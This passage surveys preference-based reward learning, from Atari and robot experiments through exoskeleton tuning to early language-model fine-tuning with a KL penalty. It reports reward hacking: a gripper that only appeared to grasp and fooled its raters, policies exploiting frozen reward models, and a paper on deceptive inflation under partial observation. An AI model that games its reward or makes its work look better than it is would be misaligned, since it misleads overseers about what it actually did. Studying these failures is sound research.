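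The program also uses the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many pairs as it will show, and each network predicts which clip the person will prefer. The program then shows the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the networks give the left clip probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11 and the program is likely to show the pair. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, and the person's answer would probably improve the predictions little.

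Choosing the questions on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most worked less well than expected. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than choosing questions at random on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random questions and dropped the ensemble, which had slowed updates to the reward model. Rahtz's early experiments also succeeded more often with random questions. He wondered whether the method selected too many strange clips and collected too few answers about common situations, but he also considered that the measure of uncertainty might be at fault.

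Zhou and Biyik (2026) write in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that disagreement is still the most common way to choose questions by uncertainty. Their method instead picks the question whose answer should give the most information about the reward model's parameters. Training many networks to estimate this takes a lot of computation, so they track uncertainty along only a few directions in which the parameters can vary, and update the estimate after each answer. On standard control benchmarks, their method needed no more comparisons than the ensemble and other existing methods, sometimes fewer, and ran much faster. But Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) still drew pairs at random for the simulated robots in *LEMUR*, because choosing them by uncertainty gave only a modest gain.

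### Removing what the rater could not see

In the standard robot tasks, the programmed reward includes a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. A person watching a video cannot see torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. Otherwise, the test would have unfairly scored the human-trained policies partly on something the raters could not judge.

They also had to remove clues about the goal from the tasks, such as a run ending early when a robot falls over. They let the run continue and added a penalty to the true reward instead, and the learner had to infer this penalty from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they hid the signals for a lost life and the end of a game, so that play looked like one endless run. They blacked out the score because a network could have learned to read the reward off the screen.

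Ibarz and colleagues kept this arrangement and found a side effect in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because the penalty for the end of a game was small and staying underwater gave it more time to shoot enemies.

### Results on robots and games

Christiano and colleagues compared three sources of reward. The first was the true reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning program received at every step. The second was a reward model trained on *synthetic* labels, produced by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The third was a reward model trained on people's labels. Most labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and each task needed between half an hour and five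 hours of human time.

The eight simulated robot tasks included a version of the cart-pole. With 700 synthetic labels, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all of them, although its results varied more from run to run. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged walker, training with 700 human labels worked significantly better than training with 700 synthetic ones. The instructions asked raters to look first at whether the robot was standing upright and only then at its speed. The programmed reward also had a simple bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for learning.

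The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. It learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders and Breakout. People gave 5,500 labels per game. On most games, these worked as well as or slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels did worse because people made mistakes, contractors disagreed with each other, and labelling came in bursts that left some stages of training with few labels.

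On Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the policy trained on human labels failed to get past the first level. Short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) also lists Breakout as a failure.

Human labels worked better than the true reward in Enduro, a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that acts at random almost never overtakes, so advantage actor-critic learned little from the true reward or from synthetic labels. Human raters helped because they tended to reward any progress towards passing a car. Ibarz and colleagues later used deep Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action, and scored 1,600 in Enduro with synthetic labels alone, compared with zero for the 2017 method. The raters had therefore made up for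 the 2017 algorithm's poor exploration, and their help was not needed with a different algorithm.

Each human-feedback curve in the 2017 paper comes from a single run, while the other curves are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. The Ant result therefore comes from one run with one set of raters, and it does not show how much of the advantage came from the instructions rather than luck.

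Human raters saw at most about half a per cent of the 50 million steps in an Atari training run, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover no more than 275,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would save little. Their estimate does not cover specialist raters or clips that take minutes to judge.

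### A backflip from 900 answers

Christiano and colleagues used tasks with a known reward to check the method, but it is most useful for tasks where nobody has written a reward. For example, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime.

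Its authors also spent two hours writing a reward for the same trick by hand:

$$r=b\,(1+0.3h+0.1v+0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the robot's height, $v$ is the sum of force times speed over the three joints, and $s$ is the robot's backward speed along the ground. The formula produced a backflip, but they judged it much less elegant.

A two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. A car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them after about 1,300 comparisons, though changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and judged the results by eye, so the results show that the method can work but don't measure how often it does.

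### Why labelling has to continue during training

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the experiments with synthetic labels. When they gathered all the labels at the start of training, some of the resulting Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

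A policy that has just started learning Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips show many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model trained only on those clips can learn that losing is bad without learning that winning is good. As the policy improves, it also reaches situations that no rater has seen, such as long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the reward model's predictions are then guesses and may be too high. If people are still labelling, they soon see clips of these rallies and can mark them down. In control tasks, people therefore have to keep labelling as the policy improves, because each improvement changes how often it visits each state.

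For the same reason, the Atari version trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. Otherwise the many old labels would have outweighed the new ones about the current policy. Discarding old labels is a compromise, because the model may also lose what it learned from them about bad behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues also tested single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks. Frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results. A still image of a robot in mid-air does not show whether it is jumping or falling, and raters need some time to understand the scene even in a single frame. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. In early experiments, clips shorter than one or two seconds saved raters hardly any time, so that length was a sensible choice.

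In another test, the reward model learned from the exact total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact numbers would seem more useful, probably because rewards there vary greatly in size and are therefore hard to predict. In the Atari experiments, where the program reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

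### A gripper that only appeared to grasp

Continued labelling helps only if the raters can recognise bad behaviour. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared in the video to be holding the object. The raters approved, which trained the reward model to score that position highly.

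The gripper failed because people labelled its behaviour incorrectly, whereas in Pong the reward model made poor predictions about situations that nobody had labelled. DeepMind (2020) therefore lists the gripper as a case of inaccurate human feedback. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

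*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general case mathematically. If raters see only part of what happens, standard training favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to them, which may not be the policy that does best. The paper proves that when the two differ, the favoured policy has at least one of two faults. In *deceptive inflation*, it makes its behaviour look better than it is, as the gripper did. In *overjustification*, it does worse at the task to make its good behaviour more visible, like a robot that keeps pausing to hold the object up to the camera.

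### Adding demonstrations

Even a perfect rater can judge only what the policy has tried. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. A random policy almost never does, so all its clips look equally unsuccessful. Ibarz and colleagues therefore first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. People or a program then compared clips of its play.

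In some experiments, they also created extra comparisons from the recordings by pairing each clip from the policy's first runs with a random clip of the expert and automatically labelling the expert's as better. The 500 initial comparisons had two clips each, so this added 1,000 more.

They tested nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game and mostly synthetic labels. With about 1,000 comparisons, demonstrations and comparisons together beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress. In Qbert, a policy trained with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

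The table gives average scores for the expert and for two policies trained on demonstrations. One policy was also trained on the full set of synthetic comparisons, including the automatic ones, and the other on the game's own reward.

| Game | Expert | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and game reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
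| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on comparisons beat training on the game's own reward only in Pong and Private Eye, but the comparisons covered less than one per cent of the policy's experience, while the game gave a reward at every step. Part of the gap arises because the reward model has trouble learning how large rewards are. The synthetic rater never errs, so each of its choices shows only which clip is better, not by how much. The reward model can learn that 100 points are much better than 11 only if it happens to see comparisons with clips in between. In Seaquest, for example, it failed to learn how much more the player earns by bringing rescued divers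 to the surface than by shooting enemies.

When contractors replaced the synthetic rater, the results were better only in Beamrider. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the contractors' labels were mistakes, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also penalized deaths in that game, though its score doesn't, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

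These results conflict with the more optimistic 2017 account of human raters. In Enduro, credit for partial progress led towards the goal, because a car that is catching up with another will often overtake it. In Pong, a hit can lead to a point or to another hit, so a policy can keep collecting partial credit without ever scoring. Whether a rater's extra guidance helps therefore depends on the game. With human labels, each study trained only one policy per game and setting, which is too few to say which outcome is more common.

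### Freezing a successful reward model

A policy that plays well does not prove that its reward model is right. To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues took the one from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the agents that had learned alongside their reward model, even though it had a finished reward model from the beginning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose steeply during training while the game score collapsed.

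The agents had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. One cause was the timing of the learned rewards, which matched the true ones closely across 1,000 steps but less closely across 25. An agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early by triggering it repeatedly without finishing the task. When labelling continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind, because raters could mark the behaviour down once it became common. Researchers later measured the same gap between predicted and true quality in language models.

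McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, repeated the test on Half-Cheetah, a task simple enough that they could vary the conditions. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and changed how long the original policy trained, from one million to eight million steps. Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on its frozen reward model did worse. Most of the clips from the longer runs showed good running, so the reward model's training data included few examples of how a runner gets from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that this is why it trained new policies poorly.

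Their tests in a small grid world also suggest that the ensemble helps in training the policy, as well as in choosing questions. With a single reward network, some new policies did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse, with a return near zero. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. A single network often gives a very high score to some state that is missing from its data. Five networks rarely all overrate the same state, so their average has fewer falsely high scores that a policy could learn to pursue.

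Frozen reward models do not always fail. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) repeated the test on two simulated walkers. On the two-legged one, new policies usually did slightly worse than the original. On the four-legged one, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels and the type of reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that a reward model that works only for the policy it was trained alongside has not captured the task. An engineer who needs only one working policy can discard such a model after training, but cannot reuse it with a different robot or a stronger learning algorithm.

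## Machines tuned with few comparisons (from 2017)

A rater watching one-second clips of a simulated robot can make several hundred comparisons an hour. Someone in a motorised exoskeleton has to walk in each gait before judging it, and may have the patience for only about thirty comparisons. Researchers working with such machines have therefore looked for methods that need only dozens. They describe the machine's behaviour with a few adjustable numbers and choose each comparison carefully.

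### A driving reward with five weights

People don't always want a car to drive the way they drive, so recordings of their own driving could teach it the wrong habits. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to compare pairs of simulated drives. Each drive lasts five time steps. Both drives in a pair begin in the same traffic situation, and the other car does the same thing in both, so they differ only in what the person's car does.

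The reward is a weighted sum of five features: how close the car comes to the edge of the road, whether it stays in its lane, how far its speed is from the limit, whether it points along the road, and how close it gets to the other car. Summing each feature over the drive gives a list of five numbers, $\Phi$, and the drive's score is $w\cdot\Phi$, where $w$ is the list of five weights. The programmer defines the features, so the comparisons only have to determine $w$.

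At first, the program treats all weight vectors of length 1 or less as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every candidate $w$ by the probability of that answer under the Bradley–Terry formula with weights $w$. This makes candidates that predicted the answer well more likely relative to those that did not. The exact distribution is hard to work with, so the program draws a sample of candidates from it.

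### Choosing the next question

Suppose only two features matter, progress and distance from the other car, and three candidates remain, all equally likely. In question 1, drive A is two units better than drive B on both features. In question 2, drive A makes three units more progress but keeps two units less distance. The hurried candidate gives progress a weight of 0.9 and distance a weight of 0.1, so in question 2 A leads by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 2 = 2.5, and the person would choose A with probability 0.92.

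| Candidate | Weight on progress | Weight on distance | Question 1: chance of A | Question 2: chance of A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hurried | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

Question 1 is useless because all three candidates make the same prediction, so they stay equally likely whatever the person answers. Question 2 separates them, with their probabilities becoming 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 if the person chooses A, or 0.06, 0.30 and 0.64 if the person chooses B.

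Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by *volume removal*:

$$\max_{\text{question}}\;\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(A\mid w)\big],\;\mathbb{E}_w\big[1-P(B\mid w)\big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the share of the total probability that answer A would remove, before the program rescales the rest to add up to 1. The second term is the same share for answer B. The program scores each question by the smaller term, which is the least it would remove whichever answer comes back. This is 0.12 for question 1 and 0.42 for question 2, so the program asks question 2. APRIL, by contrast, also favoured questions that were likely to include a good run.

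The program builds each question by searching over the starting positions, the other car's actions and both versions of the person's driving, subject to the cars' dynamics, instead of picking from a prepared list. In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) proves a bound for choosing questions one at a time in this way. To remove at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of what the best possible strategy would remove, the method needs at most $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions, or about three times as many for 95 per cent. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or from searches that find a good question but not the best one.

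Volume removal also has a flaw. If the two drives in a question are identical, every candidate gives each answer a chance of 0.5, so the question scores 0.5, higher than question 2. But the answer would be random, and the program would learn nothing from it.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) lists mutual information among the alternatives. This is the uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the program already knew the weights. Question 2 scores about 0.3 bits, while question 1 and the identical drives both score zero. Mutual information therefore also avoids pairs that a person can barely tell apart, such as merging at 60 or 60.5 kilometres an hour. A more recent alternative scores questions by regret instead of uncertainty about the weights, because the program doesn't need to distinguish between two sets of weights that lead to the same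 driving.

### What people's answers achieved on the road

Sadigh first tested the method on a simulated person with known weights. After 200 questions, the estimated weights were close to the true ones. The method did significantly better than one that set up random traffic situations and compared the best drives under two sampled sets of weights. It also did better than one that searched a fixed set of questions. The advantage over the fixed set disappeared when the program could ask about lists of feature values without having to find drives that produced them. Building questions from scratch therefore helps because the questions have to obey the dynamics of a car.

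Learning started from a reference distribution over the weights, and each person answered ten questions. People then rated the resulting driving on a seven-point scale and preferred it to driving with altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study did not show that the method can adapt a car to its owner. Sadigh attributed this similarity to the features and the simulator, which left little room for people to differ.

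Ten answers were enough partly because the weights did not start from scratch. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people answered 150 questions each for a driving task and a tossing task. After about 70 questions, the driving looked safe and sensible to the researchers. They generated questions ten at a time because generating each one separately keeps the person waiting. People again wanted nearly the same thing in the driving task, but they aimed at different targets in the tossing task, and the learned rewards reflected this.

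Demonstrations can also give the program a better starting point. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes a method that first uses a person's demonstrations to narrow down the weights and then asks for comparisons. If the program asked for comparisons first, it would use some of its questions on weights that the demonstrations would have ruled out.

Comparisons can also show how wrong a learned reward might be. In her thesis, Sadigh considered a self-driving car that uses a learned reward to predict how a human driver will behave. She calculated how large the error in that reward could be before the human's actions might cause a collision. The limit was 0.11 when the self-driving car was changing lanes, but only 0.025 when it was crossing an intersection.

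Sadigh collected 100 comparisons to estimate the actual error. Suppose the learned reward scores drive B 0.05 higher than drive A, but the person chooses A. If the person answers correctly, the reward's errors on the two drives must differ by more than 0.05. From the 100 answers, she chose an error bound of 0.1, which was small enough for the lane change but four times too large for the intersection. A reward that is accurate enough in one traffic situation can therefore be unsafe in another.

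### Thirty walks in an exoskeleton

Nobody had a good measure of comfort for an exoskeleton's wearer, whereas in driving a programmer could at least name the features that matter. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, worked with Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that has twelve motorised joints and walks without crutches. They also recorded the wearers' energy use, but it did not reflect their preferences, because the machine does the walking.

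The researchers had already computed a library of gaits, so the algorithm, CoSpar, only had to choose one. CoSpar estimates a comfort score for every gait with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which similar gaits tend to have similar scores. An answer about a step length of 12 centimetres therefore also affects the estimate for 13 centimetres. Before each walk, CoSpar draws one set of scores at random from its current estimate and selects the gait with the highest score, a method called *Thompson sampling*. As a result, it sometimes tries gaits with uncertain scores but rarely tries ones that are clearly uncomfortable.

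After each walk, the wearer compared it with the one before, because people found it hard to remember more than two. The wearer could also suggest a change, such as slightly longer steps. The algorithm recorded this as a comparison in which the wearer preferred the suggested gait to the one just tried.

Three people without walking impairments tested 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres, with 20 walks each. After five walks, the algorithm had narrowed the choice to a small range. At the end, each person ranked three gaits without knowing their predicted scores, and all three rankings agreed with the model. One of them then repeated the test with two pairs of settings, step length with step duration and step length with step width, and the rankings agreed again.

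CoSpar updates its scores for every possible gait, which becomes too slow as the number of settings grows. With ten values per setting, two settings give 100 gaits, but six give a million. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) introduced LineCoSpar, which draws a new line in a random direction through the best gait found so far before each new walk. It scores only the gaits on this line and those that already appear in the wearer's answers. With ten points on the line, the update before the thirtieth walk covers at most 68 gaits.

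Six volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, after an hour of preparation. Each gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions to tune six settings: the length, duration, width and height of the steps, and two tilts of the pelvis. The researchers then had them compare the predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling them that this part of the test had begun. The volunteers preferred the predicted gait in 20 of 24 comparisons; four chose it every time, one chose it three times and one only once. A random gait is easy to improve on, though, and the method seems to have failed for one volunteer.

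Tucker and colleagues also looked for a formula that would predict comfort without asking the wearer. They fitted it to the answers of five people, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each person had been left out once. The formula was right at least 75 per cent of the time for four people, 62.5 per cent for another, and only 12.5 per cent for the last. This person consistently preferred gaits in which the body's weight stays close above the point of support, while the formula predicted a preference for gaits that are more like falling forward and catching oneself. Relying on it would have given this wearer close to the opposite of what felt comfortable. Tucker and colleagues left tests with paralysed users, whose preferences probably differ, to later work.

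### Calibrating a predictive controller

An engineer who tunes an industrial controller faces a similar problem. A *model predictive controller* contains a model of a machine's dynamics. At every time step, it calculates which actions over the next several steps score best according to a formula, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. The engineer has to decide how far ahead the controller plans and how to set the weights in the formula. For a car, for example, these determine how heavily the formula penalises leaving the centre of the lane relative to turning the wheel sharply. Engineers often recognise a good run but have no single number to express what makes it good.

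Bemporad and Piga developed an algorithm called GLISp for this kind of search, and with Zhu they applied it in *Preference-based MPC calibration* (2020). The engineer runs the controller with new settings $x$ and says whether the result was better than the best run so far. From these answers, the algorithm estimates a cost for every combination of settings:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_i\beta_i\,\phi\big(\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big)$$

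Here $x_1, x_2,\dots$ are the settings already tried. The function $\phi$ depends only on the distance from one of these settings, and the weights $\beta_i$ determine how strongly each one raises or lowers the estimated cost nearby. The algorithm chooses weights that give the preferred settings in each comparison a lower estimated cost by some margin, with a penalty where the answers make this impossible. It then looks for new settings with a low estimated cost, giving a bonus to those far from the ones already tried. Akrour's 2011 robot experiments used much the same rule to choose the next run.

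Zhu, Bemporad and Piga tested the procedure on simulations of a chemical reactor and a self-driving car, and reported near-optimal control after a limited number of runs. They later let the engineer also call a run unacceptable, which steers the search away from similar settings. Unlike Sadigh's method, theirs needs no list of features that describe good driving. The engineer can judge by anything visible in the run, because each answer applies to the settings as a whole and nobody has to work out which moment decided it.

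### Why so few comparisons are enough

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Thirty perfect answers could therefore single out one option among about a billion. Finding the best of 15 step lengths takes at least four comparisons, and finding the best of a million gaits takes at least 20. The exoskeleton study, with 29 comparisons, was already close to that limit. It succeeded as far as it did because the wearers also made suggestions and because similar gaits feel similar. A neural network with thousands of weights has far more possible settings.

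The engineers had also solved most of the control problem before collecting any comparisons. They computed the exoskeleton's gaits in advance to be stable, so the wearer chose among ways of walking that already worked. The predictive controller likewise had a model of the machine, and Sadigh's car could plan a route as soon as it had weights. None of these systems had to learn to walk or steer from the comparisons, whereas Christiano's policies started from random movements.

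The drawback of using so few comparisons is that the answers can adjust only the weights of features the designer has included. If someone dislikes sudden braking and no feature measures it, the car can't learn that preference from any number of comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, so that the reward could, for instance, rise with speed up to a point and then fall.

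### Fewer labels for neural networks

For tasks without a ready-made controller, researchers tried to make deep reinforcement learning itself need fewer labels. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to the method of Christiano and colleagues. The first concerns the start of training, when clips from a random policy show little more than twitching and a rater has no good reason to prefer either. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore before anyone labels anything, with the reward

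$$r(s)=\log\lVert s-s^{(k)}\rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the states that the robot has already visited. A state far from all earlier ones earns a high reward, so the robot learns to move in many different ways. The first clips that people see then show recognisably different behaviour.

The second change makes better use of the robot's experience. Unlike the policy gradient methods of 2017, PEBBLE uses an *off-policy* algorithm, which can keep learning from stored steps from earlier policies. An earlier reward model assigned the rewards for these steps, and it may have been badly wrong. If it gave a stumble a reward of 0.8 and the current model gives it 0.1, training on the old reward would keep reinforcing the stumble. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the rewards of all stored steps whenever the reward model changes.

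PEBBLE taught the simulated one-legged Hopper a backflip with 50 human comparisons, down from 900 in 2017, and taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Like the 2017 demonstrations, these show that the method can work but not how reliably. Robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, still took thousands of labels, which a program supplied from the true reward.

Such a program never makes a mistake, which makes any method look better than it would with human judges. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with simulated judges that had human faults. One judge sometimes chose the wrong clip by accident, and another gave most weight to the end of a clip. Others skipped pairs in which both clips were poor or called close pairs a tie. Wrong answers did the most damage. An error rate of 10 per cent, the upper end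 of what Ibarz and colleagues found among their contractors, made the results much worse.

### Replacing the human judge

More recent methods try to avoid asking people about each new task. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. A language model reads the robot's positions and actions as lists of numbers, while a vision-language model looks at selected images from the run. The language model can follow how a movement develops but may misjudge where objects are, and the vision-language model tends to have the opposite weakness.

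PRIMT queries each model several times, varying the order of the two runs, and takes a majority vote. It usually calculates confidence in the result by averaging the model's mean stated confidence in the majority votes with the share of votes in the majority. If four of five votes favour run A with a mean stated confidence of 0.9, the confidence is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. When the two models disagree, PRIMT gives more weight to the vision-language model if the images differ a lot, and to the language model if one run is much jerkier than the other. If both models have low confidence, it records no preference.

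The language model also helps with two older problems. Before training, it writes varied attempts at the task, so that the first comparisons involve more than random movement. Later, it addresses the credit assignment problem directly by taking a run that won a comparison and changing as few steps as possible to make it lose. If a robot arm grasped a cup and the edited version closes its gripper too early, comparing the two shows which step mattered. The reward model then learns to score the edited steps differently from the originals and the unedited steps alike.

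In simulation, PRIMT did better than other methods with artificial judges on two walking tasks and six robot-arm tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried it on a real arm. But a foundation model can only judge whether a run achieves the task as described, so it could not have determined which gait felt comfortable to the sixth exoskeleton wearer.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) return to human judgements in *PrefO2O*, but reuse them from other tasks. They note that artificial labels can be inconsistent, differ from what people want and take a lot of computation. An earlier transfer method by Hejna and colleagues needed thousands of labels for each of about ten tasks, then hundreds or thousands more for the new one. *PrefO2O* uses a modest number of labels from other tasks and none from the new one.

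PrefO2O first trains a network to summarise each clip as a short list of numbers, even when the robots have different numbers of joints. It represents each comparison as the difference between the two clips' lists. On the new task, it matches unlabelled pairs of clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks that have a similar position relative to neighbouring pairs. It then copies the labels across, giving less weight to those from doubtful matches. It starts with the reward model from the earlier tasks and uses the copied labels to adjust it while the robot practises.

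Wang and colleagues report that, on two sets of robot-arm tasks and one set of walking tasks, their method matched or outperformed methods that learned from human labels on the new task. The method assumes that the tasks are related and that people want some of the same things in all of them, such as direct movements and a stable grip. But a person may want a robot arm to move quickly when it carries a sponge and slowly when it carries a full glass, and labels from the sponge task alone would not reveal this.

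## The first language models trained on comparisons (2017–2022)

While roboticists were reducing the number of comparisons to a few dozen, researchers at OpenAI collected tens of thousands to train language models. Christiano, Brown and Amodei, who had worked on robots and Atari games in 2017, joined Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) to apply the same method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They took the comparisons, the reward model and the policy gradient from control. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, came to them through research on music and dialogue.

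### Translation and dialogue

Researchers had used reinforcement learning on text before 2019, but the reward was usually a formula. Translation programs maximised BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with one written by a person, and summarising programs maximised a similar measure called ROUGE. In 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber simulated human ratings of translations by distorting BLEU scores to imitate several kinds of human error. They treated translation as a bandit problem, in which the program receives a score only for the translation it produced. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues used real human evaluations of translations.

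Work on dialogue had begun by 2012, when Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami published a method for learning a reward from preferences, and called the task "dialog control" in their title. A 2018 robotics paper, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, cites their work alongside APRIL.

In 2017, Jaques and colleagues took the KL penalty from stochastic control, the study of systems that move partly at random, and applied it to a network that generates melodies. In stochastic control, the penalty discourages a controller from pushing a system away from what it would do if left alone. They used the network from before reinforcement learning as the uncontrolled system, and based the reward on rules of music theory.

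*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) trained dialogue programs on signs that people were enjoying the conversation, such as how much they wrote and whether they laughed. It also penalized the programs for diverging from a pretrained language model. Without this penalty, the programs earned easy rewards by asking questions, and their language became unrealistic. With it, they got longer replies by being polite, supportive and cheerful. But the version that got people to write the most did not receive the highest quality ratings, so even with the penalty, a higher reward did not always mean higher quality.

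### Continuing a story in a given style

Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers). For their first experiments they trained it further on books. It then read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. Labellers saw four continuations of the same excerpt and chose the happiest or, in a separate experiment, the most vividly descriptive. With four options the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

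$$P(\text{choose }b)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where $x$ is the excerpt and $y_0$ to $y_3$ are the continuations. If one continuation scores 1 and the others score 0, labellers should choose it in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if all four score the same.

Labellers preferred text from policies trained on 5,000 human choices to the original model's text for 88 per cent of excerpts in the happiness experiment and 86 per cent in the descriptive one. Policies trained on 20,000 choices did no better. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy on a ready-made reward, the score of a program that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Labellers preferred text from the policy trained on human choices to text from this one for 77 per cent of excerpts.

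Labelling only the original model's text, before training, worked as well as continuing to label as the policy changed. In Pong, by contrast, labelling only at the start had produced some policies that never learned to win points. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that training for style needs very little data, because a pretrained language model can learn to recognise happy text from a few labelled examples.

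### The KL penalty, token by token

The reward model gives one score $r(x,y)$ to the whole answer $y$. Training maximises the average of

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

over prompts and over answers that the policy $\pi$ writes. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the reference policy. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into one term per token:

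$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Each token therefore has its own cost, while the reward model's score arrives only with the last token. Suppose an excerpt ends as two friends meet, and the policy writes "They smiled" and a full stop. With $\beta=0.1$, the costs might be:

| Token | Probability under reference policy | Probability under trained policy | Logarithm of the ratio | Penalty |
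|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| They | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| smiled | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| full stop | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole answer | 0.005 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.23 |

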